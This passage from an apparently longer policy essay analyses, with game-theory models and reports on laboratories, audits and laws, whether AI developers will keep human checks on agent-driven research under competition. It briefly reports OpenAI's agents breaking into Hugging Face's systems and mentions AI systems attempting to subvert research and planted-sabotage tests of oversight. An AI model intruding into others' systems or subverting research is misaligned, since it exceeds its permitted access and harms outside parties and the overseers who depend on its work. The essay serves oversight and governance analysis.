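*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models why better agents may not solve the shortage of human hours. If a constant share of decisions needs human judgment, human effort doubles whenever the work doubles. In a simulation where three decisions in ten were new to the agent, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but total effort still grew in proportion to the amount of work. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the model's assumptions. It would fail if, for example,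 agents learned during a task or one high-level decision settled many smaller ones.

Some of the designs don't need more hours as the number of findings grows. The hours for practice depend on the number of people, and the hours for seconds depend on the number of threads. Three reproductions a week have about a 28% chance of catching a fault whether 2 of 20 findings are faulty or 4 of 40, so they can still warn the team of a systematic problem. But with 40 findings they cover 7.5% instead of 15%, and about twice as many faulty findings get through.

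The team should therefore keep these hours fixed and limit the work that grows. If it spends fewer minutes on each sign-off, it will probably get silent approvals, like the software company. It could accept at most 20 findings a week for sign-off and mark the rest as unapproved, so that no other team relies on them. Owners should choose the 20 by how much depends on the answer, not by the size of the gain.

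Because of this cap, doubling the experiments doesn't double the number of usable findings. The team can raise the cap by reducing the checking each finding needs. The best place to start is something many threads share, such as a benchmark or scoring script. If people spend eight hours checking a script that all ten threads use, and software then blocks unapproved changes to it, reviewers no longer have to ask about blank answers in each of 40 findings.

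## Whether competing AI developers would keep these workflows

A laboratory that approves at most 20 findings a week loses little if its rivals are equally careful. If its rivals are less careful, they can act on twice as many findings, and the laboratory's managers will wonder whether they can keep the limit. A developer that adopted these workflows voluntarily can also drop them, probably without anyone outside noticing.

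### Why developers might drop them

The argument that competition will make AI developers gradually abandon these workflows has four premises: the workflows slow research, faster research brings an advantage, other people bear part of the harm from errors, and rivals can't see whether a developer keeps the workflows.

The workflows slow some research, since agents wait about 15 hours at each gate. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* gives an example of what a developer might gain without them. Karpathy, an AI researcher, had spent months tuning his setup for training GPT-2, an early language model. He then let an agent work on it overnight, and it found improvements he had missed. He concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", but only where an objective metric exists, because he thinks models are worse at work that is harder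 to measure. His advice therefore suits tuning a filter better than choosing a benchmark, where an agent left alone may be faster but wrong.

Developers also have reason to believe that moving faster would give them an advantage. The Information reports that many researchers expect the first laboratory whose AI greatly accelerates AI research to gain a lead that others will struggle to close. Nobody knows whether this is true, but laboratories will race if they believe it.

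Errors often harm someone other than those responsible for them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A false finding about a filter also wastes the computing budget of the team that relies on it, which is often not the team that approved the finding.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much research their agents do and how often people intervene, but none on whether staff understand the work. A rival can't tell from the published figures whether anyone reads a finding before approving it. Neither company has said at what level of these figures it would slow down.

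### A game between two developers

The premises can be combined in a simple game with invented payoffs. Two developers, A and B, each earn 10 units of profit a quarter before the following adjustments:

- Keeping the workflows costs a developer 1 unit in staff time.
- A developer that drops them while its rival keeps them takes 4 units of business from the rival.
- Dropping them causes errors with an expected harm of 10 units. The developer bears 30% of this, or 3 units, and people outside both companies bear the rest.

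Each cell gives A's profit and then B's:

| | B keeps the workflows | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the workflows | 9, 9 | 5, 11 |
| A drops them | 11, 5 | 7, 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 units more by dropping the workflows (11 instead of 9 if B keeps them, 7 instead of 5 if B drops them). The same is true for B, so both drop them and earn 7 each, although each would earn 9 if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders also lose 14 units a quarter.

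Visibility can change the outcome when the developers compete for many quarters. Suppose each keeps the workflows until it discovers that the other has dropped them, and then drops its own for good. Suppose also that each developer values a unit of profit next quarter at 90% of a unit now. A developer that secretly drops the workflows earns 11 a quarter until its rival finds out n quarters later, and 7 from then on. With later quarters discounted in this way, that is worth the same as a steady 11 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ per quarter. Keeping the workflows is at least as good if

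9 ≥ 11 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ

This holds when 0.9ⁿ is at least 0.5, so n can be at most 6. The workflows are therefore stable if each developer would discover the other's change within six quarters, and unstable if discovery takes longer.

The developers can tolerate a longer delay if they bear more of the harm:

| Share of harm a developer bears | Profit from dropping alone | Profit if both drop | Longest delay at which keeping is stable |
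|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 9 | Never stable |
| 20% | 12 | 8 | 2 quarters |
| 30% | 11 | 7 | 6 quarters |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 13 quarters |
| 50% | 9 | 5 | Any delay |

If developers bear 10% of the harm, they earn as much when both drop the workflows as when both keep them, so the threat of retaliation deters neither. If they bear 50%, a developer gains nothing by dropping the workflows even if its rival never finds out. The workflows are harder to sustain when moving faster wins more business. If a developer that drops them alone takes 6 units of business instead of 4, the longest delay in detection that still sustains the workflows at a 30% share falls from six quarters to three. Developers would then have to bear 70% of the harm to keep the workflows if neither could see whether the other had dropped them.

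Developers may not keep the workflows even when keeping them is stable. At any share below 50%, both having dropped them is also stable, because a developer that restores them alone falls behind. The game also assumes that developers interpret each other's behavior correctly. A burst of releases from a rival could mean that it has stopped checking its findings, or just that it has bought more processors. A developer that wrongly concludes its rival has stopped checking would end the cooperation.

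### Racing to Ruin

Economists have studied similar games in which a disaster could ruin everyone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop at any time but can't restart. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and both continue to profit from what they have built.

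If two competing firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they advance the technology only until further progress isn't worth the risk, even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

When news travels slowly, a firm that stops may fall behind while its rival continues to risk a disaster. In one numerical example, a disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the race continues. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive, racing until the disaster is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. If news takes ten units on average, firms would still stop first, even though the disaster will probably come before the news arrives. A safe future is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 times, so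 even a small chance that the rival hears in time is enough reason to stop.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Their formulas give the following results for the same example when news takes two units on average:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until the disaster |
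| About 9–17% | Both race until the disaster, or rational firms stop at once |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit (about 4% if each is 50% sure of the other) |

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make firms more willing to stop. If firms think there is about an 8% chance that a rival is rational, shortening the average delay from three units to one removes the equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once. Each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, because it now loses little by waiting. Shortening the delay further, to half a unit, makes stopping first worthwhile. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, concludes from the paper that a slowdown would need information-sharing between companies and tools for verifying it. This is reasonable, but the example suggests that a modest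 improvement in transparency between companies that deeply distrust each other could make a slowdown less likely.

The model concerns stopping development, which is a far greater sacrifice than checking findings. A disaster in the model also ruins both firms, while most false findings only waste time and computing power. A laboratory that drops a workflow can restore it the next month. The model's percentages therefore can't be applied to research checks. But the basic difficulty is the same, because a developer that restrains itself has to believe that its rivals will learn of its restraint soon enough and do the same.

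### When firms can slow down and speed up again

A later model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the choice about workflows because firms can change their speed at any time. In the model, two firms face a risk of disaster only when the leading technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed.

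If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and if it is high enough, they can, regardless of how quickly each can see the other's progress. At risk levels in between, a safe pace lasts only if each firm finds out soon enough when the other starts racing. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that races unnoticed for six months then builds a lead worth three months of full-speed development, which it keeps even if its rival retaliates. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the time a firm can race unnoticed.

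The low-risk case may be the most relevant to research workflows, because a missed error usually wastes an experiment or makes a model slightly worse. If developers consider only those consequences, seeing inside each other's laboratories won't lead them to keep checks that slow them down.

### How much the prize for leading matters

Making developers pay for more of the harm might not be enough if leading is very profitable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates these motives in a simulated race between three laboratories. The laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research.

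At the racing pace, each extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly disaster rates) by 0.083. Impatience for profits and disregard for the danger to rivals would alone make a laboratory refuse a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the laboratories' reluctance to competition for the lead. Averaged over the order in which the simulation removes the motives, this competition accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

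Gan chose how strongly laboratories respond to the contest so that they would race at the assumed speed, and these numbers depend on that choice. The catastrophe risks come from a scenario rather than data. The simulation is more useful for showing the direction of two effects. A laboratory that restrains itself achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Each laboratory also has more reason to race when there are more competitors, so the two-developer game probably makes cooperation look easier than it is.

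### Bearing 30% of the harm

An organisation may underinvest in its people's skills even without a competitor. In Gan and Gan's simulation of verification capacity, the organisation with the intermediate checker maintains a human capability of 2.46 if it bears all the harm from undetected errors, but only 0.57 if it bears 30%. At the lower capability, its people detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

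The organisation bearing 30% of the harm would have to spend extra to guarantee 50% detection, while the one bearing all of it already meets that standard. An organisation that bears a small enough share of the harm never invests in skill. When interruptions take up 20% of the time, that threshold is about 6% if they occur at random and about 3% if they come in long stretches. Long interruptions make skill more valuable because people have time to use the skill they rebuild.

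These results are simulated, and no one has measured what share of the harm from a research error a laboratory bears. But they show a weakness in the workflows that competition would make worse. The hours that protect outsiders are the easiest for a laboratory to cut, because it gets the savings while outsiders bear most of the losses.

### Signs that developers are giving up human checks

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest public example of a developer making its restraint depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned dangerous models, not the review of research findings, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic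 will drop its review steps. But it shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it would mean falling behind.

Staff at the laboratories also describe a move away from detailed review. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption" in July 2026. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he places Anthropic on step 3, where automated reviews check the work and people handle exceptions, and writes that the company is "pushing toward 4". On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check that people understand the work.

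OpenAI's Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing true ownership of model-driven research and increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". He barely looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people still read the code one or two model generations ago, but staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once.

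These are a few people's impressions, and Bodkin and colleagues selected the quotations to support their case for audits. None of the quotations shows that competition caused the change. Researchers may stop reading code because there is too much of it, or because the agents are usually right. In that case, people could stop understanding the work even in a laboratory with no rivals.

### Signs of restraint

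Some leaders of AI companies say they would prefer a slower race. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh quote both statements as evidence of a coordination problem. In the two-developer game, a developer with these preferences would rather earn 9 when both are careful than 7 when both are careless, but doesn't want to earn 5 by being careful alone.

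In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. This shows that many people inside the companies want restraint, but their appeal to government suggests that they didn't expect their employers to manage it alone. Their request also concerned the speed of development, not how researchers check findings.

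The pauses in August and September are stronger evidence because they delayed the companies' own work. Besides its two-week training pause, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

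These decisions show that developers will sometimes give up speed while their rivals continue. But the decisions followed security incidents, and much of the danger was to the companies themselves. The decisions also became public, so the companies could get credit for acting. These incentives are much weaker for research checks. A false finding may never become known, and customers can't see whether an owner spent eight minutes questioning an agent or no time at all.

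Pausing also takes a single decision by executives, while keeping a workflow requires many people to give up time every week, even when nothing goes wrong. There seems to be no public case of a developer pausing because its staff no longer understood their agents' research. So the pauses show that people at these companies can still stop the research, but not that they can judge it.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's first pause corrected. Clark, a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic, repeats a claim by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that OpenAI continued training the same model that had taken part in the attack. Clark stresses that he has no inside information and asks OpenAI to explain what it did. If the claim is right, the company improved its security but kept whatever the model had learned from the attack. METR also found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about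 twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that pauses of a few weeks have little effect on the overall pace.

### Whether the workflows pay for themselves

Developers would have no reason to drop these workflows if the workflows prevented enough wasted runs and incidents to cover their cost. No published study seems to have measured whether they do in AI research, but the assumptions used for the example team show what would have to be true for that to happen.

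Gates can save more than they cost if the team keeps its processors busy while requests wait for review. In the earlier examples, a gate saved about $2,000 per request, but processors left idle during the wait cost $1,920, which left only $80 to cover the reviewer's time. If other threads use the processors, the team keeps nearly all of the $2,000.

Reproductions have to prevent losses larger than the work they take. If one finding in twenty is faulty and reproducing it always exposes the fault, three reproductions a week expose a faulty finding about every seven weeks, after 160 hours of human work. A false finding that misdirects a major training run could easily cause a larger loss than that, but one that only prompts another small experiment wouldn't. Reproduction is easier to justify when many findings share the fault.

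The savings also often go to another team. If the filter team spends 160 hours preventing a mistake in someone else's training run, its own manager sees only lower output. A laboratory could fix this by paying for reproductions from the budget of the team that will use the finding, since that team benefits directly from the check and can decide whether it is worth the money.

Unaided practice is harder to justify by the time it saves alone. It takes twelve hours a week, or about 620 hours a year. Ten people would lose 800 working hours in a two-week stop if they could do nothing else, so practice would have to prevent more than three-quarters of such a stop every year to save as much time as it takes. It could still be worthwhile if it prevented serious harm to outsiders, but the laboratory might not count that benefit as its own.

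Human review may not always benefit the company doing it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined without a rise in reversed changes, so managers looking at that measure would see little reason to restore review.

Even workflows that cover their staff costs might not survive competition. In the two-developer game, suppose savings reduce the cost of keeping the workflows from 1 unit to zero. Both developers then earn 10 by keeping them, but either could still earn 11 by secretly dropping them. If rivals never find out, the workflows last only if they save at least 1 unit more than they cost, or if they save time as well as money and so reduce the rival's advantage. Some gates might save both. In the filter thread, a day's delay before the larger test might have made the test unnecessary.

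### Which designs would survive unforced

A developer under competitive pressure will probably keep the designs that take little time and quickly help the team that spends that time. The hours below come from the example team, and the last column is a judgment, not a finding.

| Design | Hours a week | Who benefits, and when | What an outsider could inspect | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
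| Rationales and summaries | 6 | The same team, within days | Records and predictions | Yes, but fewer people may read them |
| Gates before large runs | 3 | The same team, at once | Decisions and reasons | Yes |
| Sign-off by a colleague | 5 | Mostly other teams, later | Names and approvals | In name, with less reading |
| Human reproductions | 24 | Mostly other teams, within weeks | New code and results | Only for findings behind major decisions |
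| Comprehension checks | 4 | The laboratory, when people next have to judge the work | Answers, if someone records them | Mainly at handovers |
| Unaided practice | 12 | The laboratory, in a rare emergency | Test scores | No |
| Rotating seconds | 10 | The same team, when someone is away or leaves | Names, but not knowledge | On the most important threads |

Developers are most likely to keep records, because agents write them and need them to continue each other's work. They will probably also keep gates before large runs while processors are expensive. They probably won't keep full rotation of owners, since it slows decisions and its benefits are uncertain, but teams will still want someone who can take over when an owner resigns.

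A laboratory may keep sign-off but cut the careful reading that makes it useful. Managers and customers can see the name that sign-off leaves in a log, so the laboratory has a reason to keep it. But the log looks the same whether or not the colleague who signed read the finding. If the laboratory rewards completed approvals, its staff can keep approving findings while spending less time reviewing them.

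Practice is the part of these workflows most likely to be dropped, because nobody notices its absence on a normal day. A team that wants to keep it without outside pressure should rely on the practice people get from important reproductions. This would give them less practice than a full programme, but the team would probably keep doing it in a busy quarter.

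## Auditors and laws that could keep the workflows in place

A developer is less likely to let practice lapse in a busy quarter if someone outside the company would notice. For an outside requirement to work, it needs four things:

- An outsider can measure whether the developer meets it.
- It applies to internal research, because a false finding can shape a model long before any product is released.
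- Someone other than the developer chooses the assessor.
- Failing has a consequence, such as a fine or a hold on work that depends on the finding.

A rule that researchers must "maintain adequate understanding" would fail the first test. A rule could pass all four if it required a public agency to assign an auditor each quarter to question the people who signed 20 randomly drawn findings, and barred training runs from using any finding whose signer failed the questioning. No developer or legislature seems to have adopted anything like this.

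### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI published its *Priorities and Principles for Effective Third Party Assessments*.

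Anthropic has since acted on its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish. OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but had not yet put it in place by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

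The main strength of this arrangement is that it covers internal research. But Anthropic chose METR, and the only consequence of an unfavorable report is publicity. Redactions can also remove a lot from a report, as they did with METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace.

These evaluators check whether a company keeps its promises, so they would test what staff understand only if the company had promised something about it. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has made such a promise. But METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and interviewers could ask a researcher to explain a recent finding as easily as they could ask about safety procedures.

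A small team of auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding at an AI lab, even though it couldn't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". But six people have about 240 working hours a week, enough to complete the 22 comprehension audits in Bodkin and colleagues' proposed pilot in about a month if they did nothing else. The pilot assumes that a tenth of contributions would fail, which gives 22 audits a 90% chance of finding a failure. If only a twentieth would fail, the same chance would require 45 audits, or about two months. METR's staff also have other work to do, so they would need longer.

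### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that is much easier to measure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier do research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists such speed limits as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

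The wait applies before any release, and an evaluator could check it from the records of which model ran which job. It gives people 14 days to study a new model, but they could spend all of that time on other work. To protect human judgment, the rule would also have to require someone to show that they understand the new model's research before the wait ends.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls cover both training and deployment, but they concern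 dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats. The accord doesn't mention whether staff understand their research.

The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but there seems to be no public record of them agreeing on any since. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. A new federal task force might address this in its report, which is due within 120 days of early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

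### State and European law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Lawfare reports that the laws apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

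Neither law requires anyone to understand a finding before signing it, but a developer that put a decision gate or a comprehension check into its framework would be legally required to carry it out. This is probably the most direct way to make one of these workflows enforceable under current US law, although it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Bodkin and colleagues count Illinois's legislation among the rules already leading laboratories to adopt more process. An auditor checking a developer against its own framework would notice a missing comprehension check only if the framework included one. A law that requires a company to hire an auditor can also let the company choose the auditor, as happens in financial auditing.

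Two California bills concern the auditors themselves. In its early 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. A developer that skipped certification would have lost only that defence. AB 1405, from the same year, would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report their misconduct. This might improve audits, but it wouldn't require developers to commission them. As drafted then, neither bill addressed the skills of a developer's researchers.

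The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with human competence. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and intervene. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

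These articles wouldn't protect human judgment in a laboratory's own research. They cover a list of uses that includes hiring and credit scoring but not AI research. The Act also exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market or enter service. A bank would therefore need a competent person to oversee its AI system for judging loan applications, but the company that built the underlying model could let agents run the research behind it without such oversight.

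| Instrument | Measurable by outsiders | Reaches internal research | Assessor not chosen by the developer | Consequence | Covers understanding or skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Yes, for practices it has described | Yes | No | Publicity | No |
| OpenAI's commitment | Not yet | Yes, if carried out | No | Publicity | No |
| White House accord | No agreed method | In part | No | None | No |
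| RAISE Act | Yes, against the developer's framework | Catastrophic risks only | State officials enforce it, without a routine audit | Fines | Only if the framework does |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | In part | No | Public authorities can investigate | Fines | Yes, for high-risk uses |

### What developers could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people oversee it. The most useful one for these workflows is a retrospective on defects. The developer randomly samples AI-generated work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and records what kind of human review each item had. It later records any defects, their severity, and whether they were found during review or afterwards, then compares defect rates between levels of review.

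Suppose a laboratory signs off 140 findings after a colleague has questioned the owner, and another 140 after a colleague has only read the summary. If later checks find faults in 5% of the first group and 15% of the second, that would be good evidence that questioning the owner prevents errors, and much better evidence than a count of approvals. A comparison of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual significance level. The example team reproduces 39 findings a quarter, so it would need nearly two years to check all 280.

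The comparison can mislead if managers choose which findings get careful review. They will tend to choose important findings, which other teams use most, so more of the faults in those findings will be discovered and careful review would appear to do harm. The laboratory can avoid this by randomly assigning the level of review for ordinary findings and trying to reproduce the same number from each group.

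Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in research, and that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. They consider the retrospectives the most laborious of their measures of oversight. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share the results, which could reveal poor oversight. They single out some measures for confidential reporting to governments, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI systems to subvert research, but the retrospectives aren't among them.

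Several of their other measures are easier to collect:

| Measure | What it could reveal about the workflows | How a developer could improve the figure without improving judgment |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions agents may take, and the approval each needs | Where the decision gates are | Add approvals that nobody reads |
| Survey of AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still choose among real options | Understate what the AI contributed |
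| Software that tracks researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing agents' work | Leave the agents' output open on the screen |
| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Whether the checks work as a whole | Train the checks on known kinds of sabotage |
| Defects by level of review | Whether review prevents errors | Look for fewer defects |

Bodkin and colleagues complain that such measures have no threshold at which a developer must act. The measures also provide little information about what people can do without AI. One compares AI agents with people working with and without AI, so repeating it could reveal a decline in unaided skill. But Chan and colleagues propose this comparison for other purposes and warn that human results are hard to compare over time.

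### When a measure becomes a target

A measure often stops being informative once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a regulator required a human comment on every code change, a company could comply with thousands of "looks fine" comments. If it required hours of unaided practice, researchers could just as easily log the hours without learning anything.

Defect counts can make a laboratory look worse for checking more findings. A laboratory that reproduces 40 findings and discovers 4 faults looks worse than one that reproduces 5 and discovers none, even if both have the same underlying error rate. Developers should therefore report faults as a share of findings checked, along with the number checked and how they were selected.

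A test of whether reviewers find seeded errors is harder to game, provided the auditor writes the cases, keeps them secret and chooses who takes the test, so that the developer can't send only its best researchers. The auditor also has to count false alarms. Developers would still train people on the kinds of error they expect. That is harmless if those errors are the ones that matter, but the auditor should include a few unfamiliar ones each time.

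Auditors can also use the easily gamed figures only to decide where to look, as Bodkin and colleagues do. If nobody fails an audit because of a low comment count, staff have less reason to write empty comments.

### How far outsiders can trust the figures

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper places the best current practice at this level and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole organisation, including AI systems it uses only internally. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

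For a defect retrospective, an AAL-1 auditor might have to accept the company's list of findings. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list with the computing records, look for missing threads, and interview the people who signed. The levels describe how well auditors can support a conclusion, so even AAL-4 auditors would not assess researchers' understanding unless the audit's scope included it.

The paper also proposes ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, could withdraw their accreditation. Audit conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. This makes sense for audits that test whether people understand the research, because the person who passed may leave a month later.

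### Arguments for and against mandates

A law that binds every leading developer removes much of the competitive advantage of dropping the checks. In June, Amodei argued for stronger regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the grounds that AI advances far faster than political institutions act. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he no longer considers transparency laws sufficient. He wants mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including automated research, and an agency that can block or withdraw models. These tests would examine the models, so legislators would have to add a test of the people in the workflows.

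Opponents point to the expense. The audits themselves are cheap for a large company. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 1,000 auditor hours in Bodkin and colleagues' pilot would cost $200,000, or 0.04% of $500 million in revenue. The time researchers spend keeping up with their agents' work would cost far more. Smaller companies are exempt from RAISE and SB 53, but Lawfare reports that start-ups say such exemptions do not spare them the burden.

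Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it couldn't judge whether a researcher understands a change to it. Confidential reports to a government would help, and Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals. But with so few companies, each could still infer a lot about the others from a total. If three developers report, each can subtract its own figure and calculate the average of the other two.

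There are also too few qualified auditors. A comprehension auditor has to know as much as the researchers, and the laboratories want to hire the same people. Bodkin and colleagues describe the market for independent evaluators as new and small. A law that required hundreds of audits next year would probably produce many poor ones, which is a reason to begin with the few largest developers.

Others distrust the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who objects that Amodei's plan has no check on the officials who would enforce it and lets established companies write rules that shut out newcomers. A right of appeal and published reasons for each decision would partly address his objection. A US law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. That is a reason to keep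 requirements light, for example by using sampled audits, which delay only the work that fails.

The strongest objection may be that a law would lock in a workflow that soon makes no sense. A rule written in 2023 might have required a person to read every line of AI-written code, which nobody could do at today's volumes. Bodkin and colleagues note that when US banking regulators revised their guidance on financial model risk in 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-changing.

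A law could avoid this by requiring a result instead of a procedure. It might require the people who sign off on findings to detect at least half of a specified list of seeded errors, and let each developer decide how to achieve that, much as some US reactor rules do for operators. The list would still go out of date as agents changed, so the agency would have to rewrite its test cases every year or so, with help from the same scarce experts.
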